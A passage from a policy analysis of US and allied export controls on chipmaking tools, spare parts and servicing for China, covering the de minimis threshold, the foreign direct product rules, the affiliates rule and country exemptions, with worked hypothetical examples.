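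McGuire said allied companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. He singled out SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line. It has lost all access to American technology, but allied tools and maintenance have helped it keep running, expand and increase the share of its chips that work.

The American restrictions extend to software, including the keys that customers need to switch on a program or machine. In December 2024 BIS clarified that a key falls under the same control as the program or machine it unlocks. If BIS puts a fab on the Entity List after the fab has bought an American tool, the supplier needs a licence to renew the key.

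Immersion DUV scanners matter most, because China has no commercially viable scanner of its own. China has an estimated 340 to 350 immersion machines. If McGuire's figure of 90 bought in 2024 is right, about a quarter of them arrived that year. SMIC uses ASML's NXT:2000i class of scanner on its 7-nanometre lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (April 2026).

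A scanner needs a steady supply of parts. The laser wears out fastest. Electrical discharges excite the gas in its chamber and gradually erode the electrodes, so engineers have to replace the whole chamber from time to time. The wear adds up quickly because a laser that fires 6,000 times a second reaches a billion pulses in about two days of continuous running. The light also degrades the optics that keep it to a single colour. The nozzle that holds the film of water needs clean seals and filters, the table under the wafer wears, and the cables and hoses that move with the stages eventually fail. The main lens can last for many years, but nobody in China could easily replace a damaged one.

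Engineers also have to keep the machine accurate. They clean and inspect it on a schedule, trace faults from its records, install software updates, and measure and correct small drifts in the lens and the stages. After replacing a major part, they recalibrate the scanner, often with the manufacturer's instruments and diagnostic software. Accuracy matters most for layers that a fab prints in several passes, because each pass has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Older chips can tolerate much larger errors, so a poorly maintained scanner would probably become too inaccurate for 7-nanometre chips long before it stopped working.

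American law already covers some of this trade, since parts shipped from the United States are subject to the EAR no matter who installs them. Cymer, ASML's laser maker, would need a licence to send a replacement part from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab. This coverage does not automatically extend to parts made abroad or to the work of ASML's own engineers.

Parts can also get past the controls by moving between fabs inside China. A fab that can still buy spares legally could pass them to one that cannot. Under the EAR that would be a "transfer" and could need a licence, because the part would have a new user. But American officials are very unlikely to see it happen, and they have no jurisdiction if the part is not subject to the EAR. Using stockpiled parts carries even less risk for the buyer. BIS explained in December 2024 that moving a tool from a Chinese warehouse to the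 fab that was always going to use it does not count as a transfer. By the same reasoning, a fab could presumably install spare parts that it had imported for itself before a ban.

### What a service cut-off would do

McGuire expects cutting off servicing to shrink China's advanced chip production. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but may be able to keep making 7-nanometre chips for the foreseeable future if servicing continues. He proposed restricting engineers from allied countries through General Prohibition 10, an existing American rule that forbids anyone to service or use an item they know was exported illegally. BIS would announce that advanced Chinese fabs had probably acquired some of their tools and parts illegally, and could then require licences for work on equipment there.

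Applying the prohibition here would be hard to justify legally, because the prohibition covers items subject to the EAR and depends on knowledge of a violation. Suspicion about a whole fab is weak evidence that a particular Dutch scanner, which the Dutch government allowed ASML to sell, got there illegally.

The rival forecast is that if ASML had to withdraw, Chinese companies would take over servicing its machines. Foreign toolmakers rely largely on local engineers in China, and the fabs or new Chinese service companies could hire those who already know ASML's machines. The fabs could also take parts from some scanners to repair others and pay Chinese suppliers to copy parts that wear out. ASML would lose the service revenue, and the allies would lose a source of information about what happens inside the fabs. China would also gain a repair industry with a strong incentive to learn how to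 make scanner parts.

Both forecasts depend on how many faults Chinese engineers could fix by themselves. Suppose China has 345 immersion machines and 20% of them break down seriously each year without the manufacturer's help. If nobody can repair them, 177 are left after three years. If Chinese engineers repair three-quarters of the failures, 296 are left. These failure and repair rates are invented, and no public figures show the real ones. But the gap between 177 and 296 is roughly what the two sides disagree about.

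The same example shows why a cut-off would achieve little if sales continued. At a 20% failure rate, China would lose 69 machines in the first year even if none were repaired, fewer than the 90 it bought in 2024.

The American tools that lost their official service after October 2022 give some evidence of what a service cut-off would do. SMIC South kept operating and improved its output, so its engineers evidently found ways to keep unsupported American machines running. One way is to have parts repaired locally, as Hengyunchang does with imported power supplies for fabs on the Entity List, though that business is tiny. This evidence counts against any prediction of sudden collapse. It doesn't settle what would happen to lithography, where China is much further behind, and SMIC South had engineers from allied countries on hand throughout. A service cut-off would probably cause a slow loss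 of accuracy and capacity, first on the most advanced chips. Chinese repairers would recover part of that loss, but how much is a guess.

### Four ways to write a parts control

If governments decided to restrict parts more tightly, they would have to choose whether the licence requirement depends on the item, its use, the buyer's name or the destination. Controls by item and by destination can look alike, because a control on an item can also apply to every buyer in China. Here, a control by item covers particular parts chosen for their technical features, and a whole-country control covers all parts for chipmaking tools, advanced or not.

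| Trigger | Coverage | Ease of enforcement | Harm to legitimate trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Only the parts described; misses general-purpose parts and close substitutes | Fairly easy: the seller checks the specification | Moderate, and limited to those parts |
| End use | Potentially wide, but depends on what the seller knows | Hard: buyers can lie and distributors can resell | Low if sellers can tell the uses apart |
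| Named buyer | Everything that buyer orders | Easy to screen for, easy to evade through an unlisted company | Low for everyone else |
| Whole country | Widest | Easiest: only the destination matters | Highest, including for fabs making older chips |

Item controls suit parts whose performance can be measured. For instance, governments could restrict RF power supplies that combine several frequencies and adjust within microseconds, and leave simpler ones alone. Customs officers would not need to know anything about the buyer. But suppliers can design products just below the threshold, as chip designers have done with the limits on AI chips. Governments also have to revise the list whenever the technology changes.

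End-use controls interfere least with harmless trade, so exporters usually prefer them to broad bans. But the same vacuum pump can go into an etcher or a machine for coating spectacles. A Japanese distributor that sells ten pumps to a Chinese trading company cannot easily tell where they will end up, and the trading company has no reason to tell it.

Controls on named buyers are quick to write and easy for exporters to check, and they cover ordinary parts that no technical description would capture. But a listed toolmaker can order through a new company within weeks, while officials may take months or years to list that company. McGuire wants BIS to list all Chinese toolmakers and their affiliates, though he thinks lists alone cannot keep pace with China's fast construction and complicated corporate structures.

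One proposal is to impose country-wide controls on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size all advanced fabs use, because this would leave far fewer chances for diversion inside China. Governments could also restrict any part made for a 300-millimetre tool.

The cost would be much higher than under a narrow control, though. Fabs making chips at 90 nanometres and below widely use 300-millimetre tools too, and McGuire acknowledged that his proposal would substantially slow China's production of mature chips, which he counts as a benefit. China made 34% of the world's mature chips in 2023, and he cited a projection that its share would reach 47% by 2027. Buyers of those chips worldwide would bear some of the cost. Parts makers would lose far more sales, and Chinese toolmakers would have a stronger reason to develop replacements for even the simplest parts.

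All four depend on the main supplier countries acting together. For parts that only a few companies make, such as advanced electrostatic chucks, a joint item control looks like the best of the four. Controls on named buyers could then cover ordinary parts, as long as they also applied to the buyers' affiliates.

### What Washington has done since July 2025

Since the AI Action Plan came out, Congress has pressed for controls on sub-systems more actively than the Commerce Department has. In November 2025, a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on loopholes for chipmaking tools and their subcomponents. McGuire testified there and asked for the extraterritorial rules to apply to all Chinese toolmakers, which would block their purchases of many allied parts. Lawmakers also called for controls on parts in a February 2026 letter. The MATCH Act, introduced that April,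 would restrict spare parts and servicing as well as new tools.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) described BIS as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first year and a half, citing heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the causes. ChinaTalk wrote in June 2026 that BIS had not substantively updated the controls on chips or chipmaking tools since December 2024. BIS amended its end-use regulation in January 2026, but the change concerned how it reviews licence applications for some advanced chips. Its later rule on remote access to computing power was mainly about data centres and chips.

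BIS added 142 organisations to the Entity List in the period its 2025 report covers, though not all were in the chip industry. It also ended an arrangement that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs in China receive American tools and supplies without individual licences, and it now controls how large and how advanced those fabs may become. The published rules may be incomplete, since BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to individual companies and doesn't have to publish the letters.

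The measure most relevant to parts was the affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. Until then, a subsidiary of a listed company could normally buy American goods if it was a separate legal entity and was not itself on the list. The rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies together own at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (November 2026) gives the example of a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, which the rule would cover.

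The rule also covers companies that are owned indirectly. If a listed toolmaker owns half of a trading company, and the trading company owns half of a workshop, the rule covers the workshop, even though the toolmaker effectively owns only a quarter of it. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) adds that a covered company would face the strictest restrictions on any of its listed owners, including a foreign direct product rule if one applied. An exporter that knew a company had a listed owner but could not find out the size of the stake would have to investigate further or apply for a licence.

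The rule would make it much harder for a toolmaker to order American parts through a subsidiary. But it is based on ownership, and a listed company can control another through board seats or contracts without owning half of it. A small stake in a supplier, such as Piotech's 3% of Hengyunchang, would also fall far below the threshold. Because the rule extends only existing American restrictions, it would generally not cover sales of wholly foreign parts.

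The affiliates rule has been in force for only a few weeks so far. Under a trade truce that the United States and China reached on 30 October 2025, Washington suspended the rule and Beijing suspended its limits on exports of rare-earth minerals. BIS (2025) paused the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. On 9 November 2026, the day the pause was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). BIS did not change the rule itself. In July 2026, the introduction to the Entity List in the eCFR still contained the 50% wording, so anyone who looks only there could easily believe that the rule already applies.

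The restrictions will return when the extension runs out unless BIS acts again. The original rule came with a temporary licence to soften its effect on some affiliates in allied countries and on joint ventures with American or allied companies. That licence was set to expire on 1 December 2025, so those companies would face the full rule as soon as it returned unless BIS set a new date. Whether the rule returns probably depends more on the trade talks than on what Chinese toolmakers do, since the administration has already traded it once for access to rare earths.

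## American parts inside allied tools: the content threshold

Many of the tools that Japanese and European companies sell to China contain American parts. A part made in the United States stays under the EAR wherever it goes. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product that contains such parts normally comes under the EAR only if the American share of its value exceeds a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, usually sets that threshold at 25% for China. The threshold is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran, and zero for some chipmaking tools.

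### What counts towards the 25%

Only "controlled" American content counts, meaning parts that would need a licence if shipped separately to the country where the finished product is going. The manufacturer must ignore licence requirements that depend on the buyer or the end use, so the Entity List doesn't affect the calculation. American technology used to design the product doesn't count either.

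The formula is simple:

**American share (%) = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the foreign-made product × 100**

Both values are fair market prices. If the American supplier and the foreign manufacturer belong to the same group, the manufacturer must use the price an unrelated customer would pay. Companies do the calculation themselves and keep the records, so officials may not see it unless they ask.

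Suppose a Japanese company sells a $10 million etcher to a Chinese fab on the Entity List, and that type of etcher is on the American country-wide list. The figures in this example are invented.

| American content | Value | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber parts specially designed for this type of etcher | $900,000 | Yes: every buyer in China needs a licence |
| Pressure sensors controlled for another reason | $300,000 | Yes: every buyer in China needs a licence |
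| General-purpose power supplies | $1,200,000 | No: only listed buyers need a licence |
| Robots, cables and other ordinary parts | $680,000 | No: only listed buyers need a licence |
| Ordinary control chips | $20,000 | No: only listed buyers need a licence |

The etcher contains $3.1 million of American parts, or 31% of its price, but only $1.2 million counts toward the threshold. The counted share is 12%, so the etcher is outside the EAR. If parts restricted only through the Entity List also counted, the share would be 31% and the Japanese company would need an American licence. The rule therefore works worst where Washington relies on the Entity List, as it does for most ordinary parts.

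The high price of advanced tools also helps keep them under the threshold. Toolmakers charge for their own engineering as well as for parts, which raises the price without adding American content.

### The EUV machine that fell below the threshold

The threshold mattered in the American campaign to keep EUV machines out of China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials looked into blocking the sale themselves, and the Commerce Department audited the machine. One person familiar with the audit said the machine fell short of the 25% threshold. The machine cost $150 million, so more than $37.5 million of its content would have had to count toward the threshold. Reuters did not report the actual American share.

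The administration turned to diplomacy instead, and American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, the Americans gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government did not issue a new licence in the eight weeks it would normally take to consider a renewal, and the machine never shipped.

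Reuters relied largely on unnamed sources, and the Dutch foreign ministry said only that it had sovereign discretion over such licences. But the same government had approved the sale a year earlier, so American pressure is the most likely explanation for the change.

It was also a fairly easy request, since the Dutch had to give up a new line of business but could keep the existing one. ASML still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 because it could keep shipping older machines. A similar request about immersion DUV scanners would cost the Dutch much more. AEI put ASML's total sales to China in 2024 at nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

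### When the threshold is zero

In October 2023 BIS removed the threshold for certain immersion DUV scanners going to fabs that make advanced logic chips, so any controlled American content would bring such a scanner under the EAR. Scanners from a country that had put them on its own control list were exempt. Japan had done so that July but the Netherlands had not, so in practice the change was aimed at ASML. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December 2024 rules, says BIS made the change to force the Dutch to align.

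ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the American rules restricted some of its immersion scanners for a limited number of advanced fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* identifies two models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for which ASML had to get American licences. The Netherlands added the equipment to its own export control list on 9 September 2024, and the licensing decisions went back to the Dutch government.

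The order of events fits Rhodium's explanation. But a country qualifies for the exception just by listing the scanner, which means requiring a licence for it, even if it never refuses one. Washington got the Dutch to control these models but lost its own power to block the sales.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the zero threshold to many other tools. The extension covers tools on the country-wide list that are going to China and contain an American-made chip. The chip has to be on the US control list, but it doesn't have to be advanced or expensive, or need a licence of its own.

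A separate clause covers most other chipmaking tools, and specially designed parts for them, if they contain such a chip and are going to certain companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security initially marked sixteen companies, including several SMIC subsidiaries and fabs linked to Huawei. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) widened the clause to cover any fab in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not it is on the Entity List, if the exporter knows what the fab makes. Fabs that make only NAND chips are not covered unless they are among the marked companies.

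| Foreign-made product | Threshold | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Most products going to China | 25% | None |
| Certain immersion scanners for advanced logic fabs | Zero | The country of first export has listed the scanner |
| Country-wide-list tools with an American chip, for anyone in China | Zero | Shipped from an exempt country or one with equivalent controls |
| Most other chipmaking tools and specially designed parts with an American chip, for marked companies or advanced logic and DRAM fabs in China | Zero | Most shipments from exempt countries |

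These clauses fill a gap in the foreign direct product rules that BIS issued at the same time. Those rules cover a foreign tool that contains a chip made outside the United States in a plant that uses American technology. They don't apply on the basis of chips made in the United States, so without a zero threshold, a toolmaker could have avoided the new rules by buying American-made chips.

Japan and the Netherlands are among the exempt countries, so the clauses cover much less than they seem to. The $10 million etcher contains American chips, which would normally trigger the zero threshold. Because it ships from Japan, it is exempt, and the 25% test applies instead. Its American content is 12%, so it needs no American licence, though it would need a Japanese one if Japan controls that type.

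A Malaysian company selling the same etcher from Malaysia would need an American licence unless Malaysia adopted equivalent controls. The exemption for tools on the country-wide list depends on where the exporter is located, so a Japanese company's factory in Malaysia would not qualify. A Chinese-owned company in Japan would not qualify either. Rhodium noted that South Korea and Singapore were not exempt until they adopted matching controls, while Germany was exempt even though it had resisted American requests. BIS could end the exemption for Germany or any other country by changing the list.

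### Conditions on the parts themselves

Washington could also control the American parts before they go into allied tools, whatever share of the tool is American. Controlling a part worth 1% of a tool's price could be enough if the toolmaker had no other source for it.

In December 2024, BIS made clear that its end-use control on toolmaking applies only where the company developing or producing the tool is headquartered in China or another country of concern. The control therefore covers an American sensor for a NAURA etcher but not the same sensor for a Tokyo Electron etcher, even if Tokyo Electron plans to sell the etcher in China.

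ASML's light sources, which its subsidiary Cymer makes in California, show how a wider control might work. BIS could require a licence for each light source Cymer sends to the Netherlands, and grant it on the condition that ASML not install the light source in a scanner for China. ASML would have to report where each one went. It could still build scanners for TSMC and Intel, but if it broke the condition, BIS could hold up the light sources for those customers too. That threat would probably matter more to ASML than losing any single Chinese order.

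ASML's obvious alternative would be to buy lasers for its Chinese orders from Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese rival. The condition would then delay sales while ASML qualified Gigaphoton's lasers, but would stop them only if Japan imposed a similar condition.

AEI also sees Cymer as a way to control Dutch scanners, but it would use an expanded foreign direct product rule, and only after diplomacy had failed. Under such a rule, the US would claim authority over the finished Dutch machine, whereas a condition on Cymer's exports would restrict goods leaving California. The condition would therefore be easier to defend legally, though the Dutch government might not like it any better. According to IO+'s *Government clashes with US over strict ASML export rules* (2026), the government called it undesirable for Washington to gain more control over technology that contains American components or software.

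Conditions would be harder to enforce for ordinary parts. A company that sells thousands of identical power supplies to a toolmaker doesn't know which machine each one will go into. The toolmaker could put the American units in tools for Taiwan and the Japanese units in tools for China, and comply with the condition at almost no cost. Light sources are easier to track because they are large, expensive and few in number.

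Spare parts are a simpler case, because the de minimis rule exempts American content only when it ships with the foreign product as part of the normal sale. A replacement laser chamber from California would need an American licence to go to an advanced Chinese fab, even if ASML had first stored it in a Dutch warehouse.

### The incentive to remove American parts

Both levers give foreign toolmakers a reason to buy fewer American parts, but the strength of that reason varies a great deal.

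With a 25% threshold, it is fairly weak. If the invented etcher had $2.7 million of controlled American content, its maker could get down to 25% by replacing a single $200,000 part. It might not even need a new supplier, because it could replace a specially designed American part with a general-purpose American one that doesn't count toward the threshold. Most American suppliers would keep their orders.

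A zero threshold based on chips should encourage toolmakers to remove every American chip, and every American subsystem containing one. Doing so would gain them little, because BIS presumes that any chip was made with at least one American tool, so the foreign direct product rules would still apply to tools containing chips from other countries. A company in a country without an exemption would do better to persuade its government to adopt matching controls than to redesign its machines.

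Conditions on parts would give toolmakers the strongest incentive to replace American parts, because they could escape the conditions by switching suppliers. A toolmaker might start looking for another supplier as soon as it thought Washington was considering such conditions. American suppliers could also lose sales outside China, because toolmakers prefer to build one version of a machine, and a Japanese part first adopted for Chinese orders could end up in every tool. ASML would be more reluctant to replace its own subsidiary, Cymer, but it could move some of Cymer's production out of California. The light sources might then no longer be American-made, although a foreign direct product rule could still cover them if they used American technology.

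Allied toolmakers treat their parts lists as trade secrets, so it is hard to find out whether they have already removed American parts. The better-documented cases involve Chinese companies. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich) found that Chinese fabs were replacing American tools with Chinese ones and with tools from third countries. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with an interest in looser controls, helped pay for the study. Rhodium reported that Chinese suppliers of tools, components and materials had spent years reducing their dependence on American companies and stockpiling what they still needed.

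These cases show that companies respond when they expect to lose American supplies. ASML and Tokyo Electron have had less reason to respond, since they can still buy American parts and their countries' exemptions protect most of their sales from the zero thresholds. That could change quickly if Washington withdrew the exemptions or attached conditions to parts.

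## How US rules follow American technology into foreign-made tools

A toolmaker can get below the de minimis threshold by replacing some of the American parts in its tool, but it is much harder to replace the American machines and software its suppliers used to make the other parts. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) applies because of those machines and software, so it can cover a tool that contains no American parts and never passes through the United States.

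A "direct product" is the immediate result of using a particular technology or piece of software, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. A chip can be the direct product of an American design program. An etcher built by a Korean company can be the direct product of American engineering drawings, and some versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) then cover the chips that the etcher helps to make. The FDPR is a family of rules, each for a different combination of goods, buyers and destinations. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, counted eleven in October 2026. The November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power removed one, which covered the weights of advanced AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

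### From 1959 to Huawei

The United States introduced the FDPR in 1959, according to Silicon UK's *US To Exempt Allies From Expanded China Chip Equipment Export Rules*. For six decades it mattered mostly to specialists because it covered only foreign goods made directly from sensitive American technology and bound for a limited group of countries. BIS kept the rule's provisions in two parts of the regulations until February 2022, when it moved them into one section, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2022).

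By then the rule was well known because of Huawei. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from American goods. But Huawei designed its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan, and those chips had too little American content to fall under the EAR. TSMC's fabs used many American machines, so in May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign fabs made to Huawei's designs on such machines. Because Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, BIS widened the rule in August 2020 to cover nearly any foreign product made with that equipment if Huawei was involved in the deal.

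Under *General Prohibition No. 3*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance from that year, an item made in a foreign plant fell under the EAR if the seller knew it was going to Huawei or an affiliate with the same mark on the Entity List, if the plant or a major component of it was outside the United States, and if that plant or component was a direct product of listed American technology or software. A "major component" meant any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. In separate answers for exporters, the bureau confirmed that the rule applied to non-American companies.

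TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and stopped shipping to it in mid-September 2020, although Huawei had provided about 14% of its revenue the year before. It did so because it could survive without Huawei's business but not without American tools. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. Losing TSMC because of the FDPR was probably the largest cause, but Huawei had also lost Google's phone apps in 2019 and sold its Honor phone brand in late 2020.

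The effect weakened over time. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made with foreign tools. Stopping foreign fabs from serving Huawei was no longer enough if a Chinese fab could buy the machines to make its chips.

### Russia and the exemption for countries that joined

BIS first used the FDPR on a whole country in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The new rules covered a wide range of foreign-made electronics and other goods going to Russia, with a stricter version for the Russian military. BIS avoided potential disputes with allies that traded with Russia by exempting countries that had committed to substantially similar controls. The first exemptions went to the members of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

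South Korea was missing from the first list. Its government announced matching controls within about a week, and BIS then added it. This is a small but fairly clear case of a government changing its policy because the US threatened to apply its own rules and offered a way to avoid them. It was also an easy case, because South Korea was under strong pressure to act against Russia anyway and sold much less to Russia than it sells to China.

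Only some FDPRs have exemptions, namely the Russia rules and the rules for chipmaking tools. According to Timewell, shipments from Japan had no general exemption in October 2026 from the Huawei rule, a similar rule for Chinese supercomputing organisations, or the rule for advanced computing chips.

### The two rules of December 2024

BIS wrote that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying foreign-made tools that were built with American technology or contained chips that depended on it. On 2 December 2024, it issued two rules to stop this and gave companies until the end of the month to comply.

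The listed-tool rule, which BIS calls the SME FDP rule, covers tools on the country-wide list regardless of who in China is buying. The Footnote 5 rule covers most other chipmaking tools, but only for certain Chinese fabs, whose Entity List entries carry that footnote. An exporter can work through both rules in four steps.

Whether the rules apply depends first on what the item is. One entry on the country-wide list covers plasma etchers with at least one pulsed radio-frequency output, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and an electrostatic chuck with 20 or more separately controlled temperature zones. A toolmaker could keep an etcher out of that entry by giving the chuck 19 zones. The Footnote 5 rule would probably still cover the machine, because that rule's categories include ordinary tools as well as many parts specially designed for tools. A general-purpose vacuum pump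 fits none of the categories, so neither rule applies to it.

The item must also have at least one of three connections to American technology. It may be the direct product of certain American technology or software. A foreign plant may have made it using major equipment that is itself such a direct product. Or it may contain a chip or other item that such a plant made.

The exporter then has to consider where the item is going. The listed-tool rule applies if the exporter knows that the tool is bound for China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Footnote 5 rule applies if a marked company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, or if the item will go into equipment that a marked company makes, buys or orders. Since January 2025 the Footnote 5 rule has also covered unmarked Chinese fabs that make advanced logic or DRAM chips.

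"Knowing" includes having reason to know. In December 2024 BIS published eight new warning signs that an exporter must look into before going ahead. One is an order for advanced equipment from a fab that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is a new customer whose senior engineers also work for a company on the Entity List. A third is a bridge or tunnel between the customer's building and an advanced fab, in which case the exporter must treat the two buildings as one facility unless BIS confirms otherwise. In January 2025 BIS spelled out its power to tell an individual company, orally if necessary, that a foreign product falls under an FDPR. It must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days.

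The last step is to check for an exemption, which depends on where the exporter is and sometimes on who owns it.

An exporter that doesn't qualify for an exemption has to apply for a licence. Under the Footnote 5 rule, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign tool that doesn't need a licence does the same job, unless the buyer's entry on the Entity List sets a different policy. So a Malaysian company has a better argument for a licence if an exempt Japanese company sells an equivalent machine.

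### Why one chip is enough

Every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, in its sensors, power supplies and control computers. Under both rules, a tool has the required connection to American technology if it contains a single chip made with equipment that derives from listed American technology or software. Making a chip includes fabricating, assembling, testing and packaging it, so a chip fabricated in Japan and packaged in Taiwan would count if one essential machine in either place was American.

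BIS went further and told exporters to assume this is true of any chip. After studying supply-chain data, it concluded that American tools, and foreign tools derived from American technology, were so common in chip factories that at least one had probably been used to make any given chip. An exporter may try to prove otherwise, but it would have to trace every chip in the machine to the plants that made, tested and packaged it, and then find out what equipment those plants used. Parts makers often buy ordinary chips through distributors and may not know.

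Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes the trigger for the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) as a chip of American origin, but that is the trigger for the matching de minimis clauses. The FDPR trigger is broader because the chip can come from anywhere if American technology helped to make it.

No minimum value applies either. One $2 chip of this kind brings an entire $10 million etcher within the rules. A toolmaker can get under the 25% threshold by swapping one expensive part, but to avoid this rule it would have to replace every chip in the machine with one from a production line that had no American technology, and hardly any such lines exist.

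A controller for a vacuum valve does not need an advanced chip, and China could eventually make adequate ones on a line with only Chinese tools. But those tools would also have to be free of listed American technology, and a toolmaker in Malaysia would have to convince BIS, its bank and its other customers that the tools were, so giving up the sale would usually be easier.

### One etcher from three factories

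Suppose three factories make the same etcher for a SMIC fab that BIS has marked with Footnote 5. The etcher is not on the country-wide list, but it contains chips, and each exporter knows who the buyer is.

The first factory is in Malaysia and belongs to a Malaysian company. The etcher falls within the rule's categories, the chips connect it to American technology, and the buyer has the mark. Malaysia is not an exempt country and the company has no parent in one, so the company needs an American licence.

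The second factory is in Japan and belongs to a Japanese company. The first three steps give the same results, but Japan is exempt, so the company can ship without an American licence. It still needs any permission Japanese law requires.

The third factory is in Singapore and belongs to an American toolmaker. It needs a licence because neither Singapore nor the United States is on the list of exempt countries. A Japanese company's factory in Singapore could ship the same etcher without one, because Japan is exempt. Under the Footnote 5 rule, companies with a parent in an exempt country that ship from a non-exempt one need licences only for a middle category of more sensitive tools, which includes certain immersion scanners.

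The table adds the other two kinds of tool, and some other exporters.

| Exporter | Tool on the country-wide list, for any buyer in China | Middle-category tool, for a Footnote 5 fab | Ordinary chipmaking tool, for a Footnote 5 fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence | Licence |
| Japanese company in Japan | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
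| American company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | Licence | Licence |
| Japanese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | Licence | No licence |
| South Korean company in South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No licence |
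| Chinese-owned company in Japan | Licence | Licence | Licence |

An American company's factory in Japan would also be exempt from both rules, although other American controls might still apply to its tools.

ASML and Tokyo Electron escape most of this, but the South-East Asian operations of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are fully exposed. Smaller toolmakers in places such as Taiwan and Israel are exposed too. Although the Footnote 5 rule has global reach on paper, it has probably had its largest effect on American companies' own foreign factories.

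Neither rule does much to restrict the parts that go into Chinese tools. The Footnote 5 rule can cover a specially designed Malaysian part for a Chinese-built etcher if the supplier knows that a marked fab has ordered the machine. But parts makers rarely know the final customer, general-purpose parts fall outside the categories, and suppliers in Japan and most of Europe are exempt. McGuire asked Congress to support extending the rule to every Chinese toolmaker, which would make it apply whether or not the supplier knew about the fab. This would still do little to restrict Japanese power supplies unless the exemption also changed and the rule covered general-purpose parts.

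### The thirty-three exempt countries

The exempt countries are Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and 29 European states. The list includes every major toolmaking country except the United States, along with countries such as Iceland and Latvia that have no large toolmaker.

BIS justified the exemption by writing that these governments belong to international export-control groups and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern". That is a much weaker condition than the one for the Russia rules, because a government can have the authority to control a tool and choose not to use it. To be exempted from the listed-tool rule, countries off the list must both list the same tools and apply the same policy when they review licence applications.

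The difference probably reflects bargaining power more than security. In June 2024 the American official in charge of export controls visited the Netherlands and Japan to ask for tighter restrictions, and in July Washington told both governments that it was considering an expanded FDPR. Silicon UK, citing Reuters, then reported that Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea would be exempt. Shares in ASML and Tokyo Electron surged, evidently because investors believed the rule would have cost the two companies a lot of money. South Korea was not on the final list of exempt countries, which suggests that BIS was still settling the exemptions that summer.

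An exemption gives an ally a reason to keep cooperating, because Washington can withdraw it without public consultation; American law excuses export controls from the usual notice and comment period. But an unconditional exemption is a weak incentive as long as nobody expects it to end, and a threat to withdraw it gradually loses force if Washington has never carried it out. The MATCH Act is partly an attempt to make that threat credible again. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

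### Did the rules change sales?

American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese fabs slowed after December 2024. The timing and the group of companies affected are both consistent with the rules having closed the route through foreign subsidiaries.

This is still thin evidence. Tools cost millions of dollars each and arrive in batches, so sales can be low in a single quarter by chance. The companies had about four weeks between publication and the deadline, and Reuters had reported the plan months earlier, so fabs had reason to order early. Some of the slowdown could be due to tools having already been delivered. On the same day, BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed several other controls, and sales figures can't separate the effects of these changes.

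ASML's sales provide a rough comparison because the Dutch company was exempt from the FDPR. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. China provided 19% of its total revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The two measures differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the drop, so something other than the FDPR was holding back ASML's Chinese business relative to the rest.

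Several causes are possible. Chinese fabs may have needed fewer scanners after purchases that more than doubled their stock of DUV machines from the end of 2023. Demand for AI chips elsewhere raised ASML's sales to other customers, which lowers China's share even if Chinese orders hold steady. The Netherlands had tightened its own controls in September 2024. Chinese toolmakers also kept taking orders from foreign rivals. The broker Bernstein put their share of tool sales in China at over a quarter in 2026. The same causes would also have reduced American sales, with or without a new rule.

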